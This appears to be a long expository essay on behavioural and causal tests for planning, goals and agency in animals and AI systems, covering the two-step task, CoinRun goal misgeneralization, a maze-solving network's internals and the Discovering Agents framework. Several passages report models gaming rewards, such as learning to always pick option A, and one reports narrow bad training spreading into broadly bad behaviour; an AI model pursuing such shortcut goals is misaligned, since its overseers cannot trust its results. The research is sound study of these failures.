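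In the two-step task, the expected visits after A are 0.7 to state *a* and 0.3 to state *b*. The calculation is the same as the model-based one above, so the agent switches after a reward that followed a rare transition. If the illness lowers the stored reward for that flavor, the value of the lever falls immediately, so the agent also passes the devaluation test. The agent can also show latent learning, because it can count visits in a maze without food and add the rewards later.

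The difference from planning appears on longer routes. Suppose a rat starts in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to room 1 and then room 3, which contains a large meal. The right door leads to room 2 and then room 4, which contains a crumb. The rat learns to go left. The experimenter can then change one of two things without letting the rat back into the hall.

- **Reward revaluation:** The experimenter swaps the meal and the crumb and lets the rat discover this by placing it directly in rooms 3 and 4. Back in the hall, a planner goes right. So does an agent with a successor representation, because its stored visits are still correct and only the rewards have changed. A purely model-free agent goes left, because the values it stored for the two doors have not changed.
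- **Transition revaluation:** The experimenter leaves the food alone but swaps the passages, so that room 1 now leads to room 4 and room 2 to room 3. The rat discovers this by starting in rooms 1 and 2. A planner that updates its map again goes right. The successor representation still records that the left door leads to room 3, because the agent has not walked through that door since the change, so it goes left.

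A closed road is a change in transitions, and the route-finding database failed for the same reason. Transition revaluation is therefore a better test for planning than devaluation. It still isn't conclusive, because an agent could correct its stored visits by replaying old experiences between training and testing.

### Networks trained without a model

Akam and colleagues wrote their agents by hand, but a trained network can learn a similar strategy without anyone specifying it. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used a model-free method to train a recurrent network, which carries internal activity from one step to the next, on a version of the two-step task. The network received its last action and reward as input. In each episode, one randomly chosen second-stage state gave a reward 90 percent of the time, and the other did so 10 percent of the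 time. After training, the researchers froze the network's connections, so it could adapt to a new episode only through its changing activity. Its choices clearly showed the model-based pattern.

Wang and colleagues note that a model-free system with a suitable representation of the task could produce the same pattern, and they suspect "this may be how our network in fact operates". Their setup makes this plausible. The probabilities of moving between states never changed between episodes, and at any time one of the two states was the good one. The network only had to keep track of which one, and could then use a fixed rule to choose its action. They also cite evidence that recurrent networks trained on more varied tasks, such as random mazes, can come closer to real planning, and researchers have since found internal evidence of planning in a model-free agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.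 The experiment shows that a training method does not determine how the trained network will choose, but it doesn't show that this network planned.

A system that plans can also fall short on a behavioral test for planning. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) tests DeepMind's MuZero, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to search. The test has two targets. After the agent has learned to head for the first, the rewards change so that the second becomes better, but the agent gets new experience only in the area around the first. If it makes full use of its model, it should then head for the second target from anywhere. On a simple task called Mountain Car, MuZero did much better than a standard model-free method but fell well short of ideal model-based behavior, possibly because its model had not learned the change properly. Somebody who had only the behavioral result might doubt that MuZero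 plans, although its code contains a search.

Limiting the new experience to one area serves the same purpose as withholding the pellets. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) explains that most learning algorithms, with or without a model, eventually adapt if they can revisit the whole environment, and that other techniques can also speed up relearning. Quick recovery after a change is therefore weak evidence of planning unless the experimenter controls what the agent has seen since.

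### The same tests on language models

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 language models on a text version of the two-step task, in which choices lead to treasures. Larger models showed more of the model-based pattern, and GPT-4 scored well above the human average. In tests on five of the models, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the model-based score by 65 percent on average, and asking the model to take a step back and identify the relevant principles first raised it by 119 percent. The score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and the model may do some of the reasoning in the text it writes before choosing.

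A language model may also pass a behavioral test by extrapolating from descriptions of the expected behavior in its training text, an explanation that does not arise for rats. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) examined 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states in them, such as anxiety or helplessness. None of the studies ruled out the possibility that the model was extrapolating from text about how people behave in such states. The two-step task is open to the same objection, because published papers explain what a model-based participant does after a rare transition.

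The 2026 study of latent learning by Xiong and colleagues has a different problem. They trained language models with up to 8 billion parameters in two stages. In the first, a model answered math problems or carried out tasks on a computer or phone screen, and the training made its own answers more likely, whether they were right or wrong. In the second, correct answers earned rewards. The average score of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on six math benchmarks rose from 9.4 to 22.3 percent in the first stage and reached 41.3 percent after the second, compared with 40.6 percent for a copy that had received rewards throughout. Xiong and colleagues conclude that language models show latent learning, as Tolman's rats did.

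These results only loosely resemble those of the rat experiments. The rats improved abruptly when food appeared, which revealed knowledge that their earlier behavior had not shown. The language models improved substantially before any reward, so their learning was not hidden in the same way. Making a model's own answers more likely may only have led it to use existing abilities more consistently. The paper's proof that unrewarded training helps also assumes that the answers this training favors tend to be the more useful ones. The final advantage over models that received rewards throughout was only 0.4 to 3.1 points on the math average. More than half of the 3.1-point gain came from a competition benchmark on which the model solved three problems instead of none.

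In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, McClelland and colleagues (2025) define the term more as Tolman did, as learning information that is irrelevant to the current task but might be useful in a later one. They argue that systems tend to fail at this if they store what they learn only in their trained connections. In their experiments, a system generalized better on many tests when a retrieval mechanism gave it access to relevant past experiences.

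Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, looked for Tolman's maps inside copies of the small language model GPT-2 that they had trained on movements through a grid. The copy trained on random walks developed a map-like system of coordinates, while the copies trained on goal-directed paths kept relying on the sequence of directions they had been given. Random walks also produced the better map in the comparison of the two Manhattan taxi networks.

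In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) found that models with more than about ten billion parameters could infer unstated relationships, even between things with invented names. The models mostly stored links between pairs and combined them when needed, instead of placing everything on one overall map. By altering the stored links, the researchers implanted false memories that changed the models' behavior in predictable ways. A system that combines links at the moment of choice should cope well with transition revaluation, since changing one link changes every conclusion that depends on it.

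*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close to a devaluation test, because it checks whether an agent pursues something that has no value. The agent, in a grid world, had to fetch a key to open a door blocking the way to its goal, and it succeeded every time. But goal-like objects that had no use in the task also influenced its behavior. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training data. If so, the agent combined goal pursuit with something like a habit, as people do in the two-step task.

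### What each test rules out

Whether one of these results is evidence of planning depends on which simpler strategy could have produced it.

| Result | Evidence against | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt improvement when food appears in a familiar maze | Habits built only by reward | Successor representation |
| Less pressing for a devalued outcome, tested without outcomes | Stored action values | Successor representation |
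| Switching after a reward that followed a rare transition, corrected for earlier correct choices | Simple model-free learning | Reward-as-cue, latent-state, successor representation |
| Gradually fading influence of earlier trials | Reward-as-cue | Latent-state, successor representation |
| Success when the transitions reverse | Simple latent-state rules | More elaborate latent states |
| Correct choice after transition revaluation | Successor representation without replay | Replay before the test |

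Each row holds only if the subject has not already learned the right answer elsewhere. For a language model, an experimenter could make this more likely by using invented places, changing a single connection between them, and asking for a choice several steps away from the change. A correct choice would then be hard to explain by memorized descriptions of the experiment or by stored values, but it would not show whether the model had compared several routes or found only one.

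## A game-playing agent whose training behavior fitted two goals

In the devaluation studies with snacks, the experimenters may have misjudged what their participants wanted. Developers can make the same mistake about an AI system they trained. The best-known example is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used a simple video game called CoinRun. The player's character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

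The researchers trained a neural network to play by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. The network practiced for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorizing a few sequences of moves. In every level, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still coped with the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. It differs from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

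An agent that ignores the coin still often picks it up, because the coin is often in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, while a program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

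### Why the training runs could not separate the goals

Suppose an observer of the training runs considers two hypotheses, that the agent seeks the coin (C) and that it seeks the end of the level (E). Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

P(C | runs) / P(E | runs) = P(C) / P(E) × P(runs | C) / P(runs | E)

Both hypotheses predict the same run on a training level, so the last ratio is 1. An observer who starts with even odds multiplies them by 1 for each of 100,000 levels and still has even odds.

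A single level with a moved coin changes the odds. Suppose that both goals start out equally likely, and that a coin-seeker would collect 95 percent of moved coins while an end-seeker would run into 55 percent of them by accident. If the agent misses the coin, the odds that it seeks the end are 0.45 to 0.05, a probability of 90 percent. If it gets the coin, the probability that it seeks the coin rises only to 63 percent. Real agents can be harder to tell apart. Armstrong and colleagues also produced an agent that sought coins but got only 71.7 percent of them, so an observer would need more levels to recognize it.

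*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls it *goal-environment ambiguity* when two goals produce the same behavior in training but not elsewhere, and proves that training in such an environment may lead to goal misgeneralization. Predictions of what the agent will do when the coin is moved must then rely on the prior odds of the two goals, based for example on what networks learn most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favor substitute goals that are simpler to detect than the intended one or that give more frequent feedback.

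Two hypotheses were also not enough to explain the agent's behavior. The network's second output, the critic, estimated future reward. Its estimates were high at the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the character passed through and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. "Move right" therefore predicted the agent's moves better than "reach the end", which no ordinary level could have shown.

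The goal "move right" is so simple that a mechanical rule, "press right and jump over whatever is in the way", might predict the agent's behavior about as well. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the agent planned, although it is good evidence that the agent did not pursue the coin. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization can occur in a network that has not learned to search, and they did not test whether this one had.

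Greater variety in training can separate the goals, because an agent that runs to the end then loses points. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior when the coin was moved. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make an agent seek coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the top-right corner of a maze, the agents kept relying on its usual location unless the cheese had appeared over quite a large area during training.

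Developers may not know in advance which variations matter. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a method for finding them, which trains an agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. For an agent that always runs to the end, those are levels with the coin somewhere else. The method reduced goal misgeneralization.

### What past behavior can guarantee

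Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far a system's past behavior determines its behavior in new situations if a world model guides its choices. They assume that the system acts as if it had a model of causes and effects and always chose the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume the model is *grounded*, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of every available action in the conditions where the observer has watched the system. The model is a mathematical description of the system's decisions, and they make no claim about what is physically inside the system.

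Many causal models can fit the same observations but give different predictions for new conditions. For two actions *a* and *b*, let Δ be the expected utility of *a* minus that of *b* in the new conditions, under the system's model. The observer calculates the lowest Δ that any fitting model allows. If it is above zero, *a* has higher expected utility than *b* under every fitting model, so the observer can be sure that the system won't choose *b*. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so without observations Δ could be as low as −1.

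The simplest version of the bound applies when the new conditions fix some variable at a value *z*, the outcome is either success or failure, and the system has no further information about the case:

lowest Δ = P(*z* and success, under *a*) + P(*z* and failure, under *b*) − 1

The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 1 and 0 to help as many patients as possible. Its developers want to use it for people who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a certain level. In the existing data, 40 percent of patients already had that blood pressure. All of them recovered under treatment 1, and half recovered under treatment 0.

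| Share of all patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Already at the level and recovered | 40% | 20% |
| At another level, so response at the new level unknown | 60% | 60% |
| Possible recovery rate with the second drug | 40–100% | 20–80% |

In the worst case for treatment 1, it helps 40 percent of patients and treatment 0 helps 80 percent, so the lowest Δ is −0.4. In the best case, the rates are 100 and 20 percent, so the highest Δ is 0.8. The observer therefore cannot rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues give two models that match the data exactly. In the first model, treatment 1 helps 80 percent of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 helps 20 percent. In the other model, the rates are 40 and 80 percent. A system with the first model would choose treatment 1 and a system with the other would choose treatment 0, though they had behaved identically until then.

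If recovery rates among patients already at the new level stay the same, the lowest Δ rises above zero once those patients make up more than two-thirds of the total. The observer can then be sure that the system won't choose treatment 0. Behavior supports predictions about new conditions to the extent that those conditions were already common when the behavior was observed. In CoinRun, the coin was at the end of every training level, so the observer had no cases with the coin elsewhere.

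Varied test conditions help because they supply more matching cases. Suppose the system will work with patients whose diet and blood pressure are both fixed. In the original data, only patients who happen to match on both are informative, but in a trial that fixes everyone's diet, they only have to match on blood pressure. If the system's model is grounded in several such trials, the observer can use the tightest limit that any of them provides for each action. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure will change, not how, the lowest Δ goes back to −1, so past behavior rules out nothing.

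These are worst-case limits, which allow for any model that fits, even a contrived one. Further assumptions about cause and effect can narrow them. The limits also assume that the observer knows the system's utility, which observers of the CoinRun agent did not. Bellot and colleagues show that if the system may have adopted another goal, and the observer can assume nothing about how it relates to the intended one, no prediction is possible. If the observer knows that the two goals are partly related, some information remains. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own notion of health, and at least 90 percent of real recoveries count as healthy by that notion. The guaranteed minimum for treatment 1 over treatment 0 then falls from −0.4 to −0.64, and the minimum for 0 over 1 falls from −0.8 to −0.82.

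### Looking for the goal inside a maze-solving network

Evidence from inside an agent might identify its goal when its behavior fits more than one. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the cheese-seeking agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went toward the corner.

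Mini and colleagues first tried to predict the network's choices without looking inside it. They took about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner separated. Using three distances, they predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. The network was more likely to go for cheese that was near the corner, a short walk from the fork, or close to the fork in a straight line. The straight-line distance mattered even after they allowed for the length of the walk, whereas only the number of steps would matter to an agent that planned the quickest way to a reward.

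The researchers then looked at the network's activity about halfway through its processing, where it has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of values. In 11 of the channels, the values followed the cheese's location. To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their values with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11 percent.

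Raising just one of the 32,768 values often made the network head for the corresponding spot in the maze. This worked best for spots near the path to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than any of these edits, so the network probably had other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers had not found.

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal, but the channels might only represent where the cheese is. One experiment favors this more modest description. The researchers recorded how the network's activity differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference often made the network behave as if there were no cheese, but adding it did not make the network seek cheese more. This would be expected if subtracting the difference removed information about the cheese, while adding it supplied information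 the network already had. Under either description, the channels encode a location and not the moves that lead there, so they do not represent a plan.

The internal evidence predicted the effects of interventions imperfectly, and it did not predict what the unedited network would do in a new maze. The 82.4 percent accuracy came from measuring the mazes. Knowing that a channel tracks the cheese does not tell us when the network will go to the cheese instead of the corner. An earlier online account, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, adds that the team had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal and had treated other behavior as exceptions. They later decided that this was a mistake and that the network's goals were richer than those two.

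*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more pessimistic about finding goals inside networks. It describes training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then training a classifier to identify each network's task from its connection weights. The classifier failed, which the paper attributes to goals not being directly encoded. But these networks only sorted data points into classes and had no environment to act in. The classifier also used only their weights, whereas Mini and colleagues examined the network's activity while it was choosing a move, and could change that activity to see what happened.

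### Language models

Researchers have since produced similar effects in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a close equivalent of CoinRun, in which the correct answer to every training question was option A. Picking the correct answer therefore earned the same reward as picking the first option, and the model learned to pick the first option rather than the correct one.

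Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a language model that could search the web and run code. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 math problems, for which code helps. In one experiment, every factual question carried a label that looked like an entry in a web index. They then put the label on school math problems, where a search is useless. The model searched on 40.1 percent of these problems with the label and 0.9 percent without it. Its accuracy hardly changed (83.0 percent with the label and 84.4 percent without), so a developer who checked only the answers would probably not have noticed the needless searches.

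When Yang and colleagues instead put code-related labels on the math problems in training, the model did not start running code on factual questions. It had improved steadily on factual questions but made little progress in math. The researchers suggest that a model associates a misleading cue with a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. If so, more capable systems may be more prone to this failure. A penalty for searches that a second model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the effect.

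It is less clear that the model had acquired a wrong goal. It may still have been trying to solve the math problem, and the label may have triggered a search out of something like habit. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* similarly distinguishes learning a shortcut *policy* from learning a shortcut *reward function*. The multiple-choice model is also ambiguous, since "always pick A" can be a goal or a reflex.

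### Three questions about a goal

We can ask whether a system pursues a goal, which goal it pursues, and whether it will keep pursuing that goal in new conditions. Each question needs different evidence.

Langosco and colleagues applied the agent-and-device formula of Orseau and colleagues to artificial paths through a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Some paths led efficiently to the goal's former location, and the formula gave a probability of more than 99.9 percent that these came from an agent. Other paths imitated a system that had memorized one route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere. The formula gave these a probability of about 7 percent. A system can therefore be clearly goal-directed while pursuing the wrong goal.

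To find out which goal the agent has, an observer has to list candidate goals and create a situation where they lead to different behavior. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, so its goal was closer to "yellow" than to "line". Such a test can only separate goals the observer has thought of, and "move right" might have gone unnoticed if nobody had made the wall permeable.

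Persistence depends partly on how the system was trained. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages with different targets. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including colors and shapes it had never seen, and scored every object based on the agent's choices in some of the pairs. For 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent even where training had not constrained them. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. Shape usually mattered more than color, unlike in the test with the yellow gem, so a tendency in one set of agents may not hold for others.

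Language models can also carry behavior learned in one setting into others. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding beneficial traits in a single domain also improved behavior in seemingly unrelated domains and made the models harder to push toward harmful behavior. Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). These results are evidence that behavior persists, but they don't establish whether the models were pursuing a goal or had acquired a general style of behavior.

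## Testing for agency by changing what actions lead to

A tester who can't look inside a system can change what its actions lead to and see whether it acts differently. The devaluation experiments on rats did this by spoiling one of the rewards. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) generalizes the idea by defining an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

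Kenton and colleagues contrast a firm with a rock. The firm sets its price to maximize profit, and it would probably set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They argue that the agent-and-device formula of Orseau and colleagues could wrongly classify the rock as an agent, because the formula considers only a system's actual behavior. The formula is also of little use when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, because no description of a goal is much shorter than a description of that choice. The causal test still applies there, because even a simple policy can adapt to a change in what its actions lead to.

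### Causal graphs and mechanism variables

An ordinary causal graph has a variable for each thing of interest and an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, changes the second. In the opening example of *Discovering Agents*, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares and chooses to go left or right. It goes the way it chose 75 percent of the time and slips the opposite way 25 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and otherwise on the left. The graph has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

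This graph would look the same if the mouse chose by reflex, so it doesn't show whether the mouse moves for the sake of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a *mechanism variable* for each ordinary variable, which specifies how that variable depends on the ones before it. In the mouse example, these are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice, and the rule that places the cheese. An agent chooses its decision rule in light of the other mechanisms, so researchers' common assumption that mechanisms don't affect one another fails when one of them is a decision rule. The assumption does hold in other cases. For example, the same law relates altitude to temperature in a flat country and a mountainous one.

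The test relies on lasting changes to a mechanism rather than interference in a single run. If the experimenter changes the ice for every run, the mouse can learn about the change and adopt another decision rule. It has no chance to adjust if she shoves it to the left once without warning.

### Finding the mouse's goal by experiment

The procedure holds all but two variables fixed, varies one of the two and checks whether the other responds. In the original conditions, the mouse gets the cheese by going right if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability of getting the cheese this way is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 for going left.

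| Conditions | Cheese if it goes left | Cheese if it goes right | What the mouse does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 70% | Goes right |
| Moves as chosen only 25% of the time | 70% | 30% | Goes left |
| Cheese on the right only 10% of the time | 70% | 30% | Goes left |
| Cheese awarded by coin flip, wherever the mouse is | 50% | 50% | Ignores changes to the ice |
| Position set by coin flip, whatever the mouse chooses | 50% | 50% | Ignores changes to the cheese's location |

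The mouse switches sides when the experimenter changes the ice or the cheese's placement, so the graph gets an arrow from each to the decision rule. The two coin-flip experiments then separate the mouse's goal from its means. Once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to the ice, so position was only a means. The cheese can't be a means to anything else in the model, because nothing in the graph comes after it. The mouse also stops responding to the cheese's placement once its choice has no effect, which confirms that it was responding because of the consequences. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow like the one from the cheese's placement *terminal*. The procedure labels the variable at the arrow's source a utility and the variable at its end a decision, and an agent has at least one of each.

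The procedure provably recovers the correct graph under certain assumptions. The agent must always choose the best policy available, must not switch between equally good policies for no reason, and must be able to respond to each change. The experimenter must be able to make every variable depend on its causes in any way she likes. A real mouse acting out of habit would violate the first assumption. The procedure can also miscount agents, because it treats a person and a robot assistant who share a goal as one agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* proposes a behavioral test that counts a group as one agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behavior.

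The added variables can reveal influence that an ordinary graph omits. Tom Everitt, a coauthor of the paper, had earlier proposed with other researchers that a content recommender be trained on clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past user data. If recommendations affected people's opinions differently, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By the causal test, the recommender would therefore be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

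### A thermostat and two route-finders

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the thermostat as an agent. The database of turns fails in the same way when a road closes. The searching program passes, but only if it gets the updated map, so the tester has to make sure the system receives information about the change.

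Whether the searching program counts as adapting also depends on what we call its policy. Its code does not change when the road closes. If its policy is the rule that takes a map, a location and a destination and returns a turn, that rule stays the same. The program adapts only if its policy is the rule that takes just a location and a destination and returns a turn, and the map counts as information about how the world works. The same question arises for language models, which learn about changes by reading about them.

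Passing the test doesn't require search. A much larger database, with a separate entry for every combination of closed roads, would change its route just as reliably. Block's conversation machine could also pass, since its programmers stored sensible replies to any announcement an interrogator might type. The causal test is therefore still behavioral, but more demanding, because the system has to behave appropriately in conditions the tester sets.

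### Networks with fixed weights

The definition applies awkwardly to trained networks, because developers usually freeze a network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, when training ends. Kenton and colleagues say a policy learned by reinforcement learning is in general not an agent, because it would change only if someone retrained it in a different environment. They count the training process as the agent. Similarly, the thermostat becomes an agent if we include its designers, who would have built it differently if they had known that the heater cools. CoinRun fits this account. The trained network didn't adapt when the coin moved, but training on more varied levels produced a network that sought coins.

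In the comments on zac_kenton's (2022) summary of the paper, also called *Discovering Agents*, Everitt applied the same reasoning to spinal reflexes. A reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so he regards it as inheriting its agency from evolution. He suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that are agents in themselves, such as people, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Roman Leventov, commenting on the summary's LessWrong copy, objected that most people think of agents as physical systems, so including the creation process is counterintuitive.

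Including the training process also makes the test much less useful for deciding whether a system plans. A bottle cap would pass if its designer were included, as would the database of turns if the people who recompute it were included. Someone deploying a network needs to know what the network itself will do when conditions change, which may happen after training has stopped.

A network can adapt while its weights stay fixed. The recurrent network trained on the two-step task adapted through changes in its internal activity, and a language model can read in its input that an action now has a different effect. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a later post by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, treats adaptation as a matter of degree. It uses Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. It puts language models in the last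 and highest group because a user can teach them some things in the prompt. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts, how well it performs afterward and which changes it can handle.

Suppose a deployed model learns from its instructions that the "archive" command now deletes files, and it stops using the command to store them. It has adapted in the sense that matters to its user. As with the route-finder, whether its policy has changed depends on whether we treat the instructions as information about a change in the environment or as another input to a fixed rule.

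Models do worse when nobody announces the change. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on simulated decisions in areas such as finance and healthcare. In each case, a model saw several measurements and chose one of four actions. A hidden rule set the reward for each action, and the model could investigate the rule by making up cases and seeing the rewards. Partway through, the rule replaced one of the measurements it used with a different one and reversed the effect of another.

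The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67 percent on a scale where random choice gets 0 and perfect choice gets 100. GPT-6 Sol scored 62 percent and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 8 percent. The models also described the rule before and after the change. On a measure of how accurately these descriptions identified what had changed, the same three models scored 64, 48 and 6 percent. Keeping the rule constant raised the average decision score by 6.2 points, and leaving earlier cases and choices visible raised it by 9.4. GPT-6 Sol scored about the same whether or not the rule changed, so its main difficulty was probably learning the rule in the first place. A system that doesn't adapt may therefore be indifferent to the consequences of its actions or may not know what they are.

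### How much depends on the modeler

Running the full procedure on a real system would take many experiments. Kenton estimated in the comments on his summary that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, because each pair needs an experiment. But the simplest version in the paper may also have to try every setting of the other variables. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are 380 ordered pairs and up to 262,144 settings of the other 18 variables for each pair. More efficient methods exist, and a modeler can merge variables, but each change to a mechanism still requires enough runs for the system to learn about it. Everitt told critics that he wasn't very worried about practicality. He thought the work was valuable mainly because the experiment could be run in principle, which makes arguments about agency more precise.

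The result also depends on which variables the modeler includes. Kenton and colleagues give an example with a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself and whether it reads correctly. With all three in the model, the procedure labels the blueprint a decision and correctness its goal. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out correctness makes the thermometer the goal. None of these answers is unreasonable, because somebody did design the thermometer to read correctly, but a reader who saw only the graph without the blueprint might think the thermometer itself was making a choice. Kenton expects that merging variables will usually not change whether the procedure finds any agency at all, though he had no results to support this. The abstract of the journal version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, limits the claim to discovering agents "given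 a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

A more basic objection is that the definition of a mechanism variable is too vague. MacDermott and colleagues showed that a mouse that sees cheese and moves toward it counts as an agent in a model with some variables labeled as mechanisms, but not in an essentially identical model without those labels. Their own measure of goal-directedness avoids this problem and gives a score instead of Kenton and colleagues' yes or no. However, MacDermott and colleagues concede that experiments like Kenton and colleagues' might be better for identifying a system's real goals.

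Ryan Carey made a similar criticism in the comments on Kenton's summary, saying that to apply the definition to a physical system, we need to know what counts as a policy and what counts as a representation of an action's influence. Everitt answered that repetition provides a natural division between ordinary variables and mechanisms. If a program repeatedly chooses among slot machines, each choice and payout is an ordinary variable, and the rule it carries from one round to the next is a mechanism. Leventov objected that people and other reflective agents can change their policy in response to a single event, so the division by rounds fails. A language model that changes its policy after reading one announcement is an example.

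*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that a system is an agent only relative to a frame. The frame includes a boundary around the system, a set of causal variables, a standard for what counts as pursuing a goal, and a decision about which changes in behavior count as adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. This conclusion seems too strong, because two testers who choose the same boundary, variables and timescale should get the same result, and the system determines that result. But a report that a system is an agent is incomplete unless it specifies these choices, especially whether the boundary includes the training process.

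### Testing what a system intends

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses a related test to find out which outcomes a system is acting for. An agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, also destroying Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. But he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

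An agent can also have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Suppose Alice donates to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, so donating is worth 6 − 3 = 3. If she were guaranteed one of the benefits, keeping her money would be worth only 2, but with two guaranteed it would be worth 4. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes Y that satisfy this condition:

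expected utility of the chosen policy ≤ expected utility of an alternative, with Y fixed as it would have been under the chosen policy

Any two of Alice's benefits form such a set, so she intends all three. She also gets the charity's newsletter, which is worth nothing to her. The newsletter doesn't belong to any smallest set, because removing it never makes a difference.

This version requires knowing the agent's utility and beliefs. In the behavioral version, the tester fixes an outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the system chooses the best policy under every possible change and switches only when it gains from switching. They apply the test to CoinRun. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent trained on ordinary levels, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not by itself its reason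 for going there. The agent trained with varied coin positions no longer headed for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it intended to get the coin. The same reasoning suggests that the agent that ran on through a permeable end wall had not intended to reach the wall.

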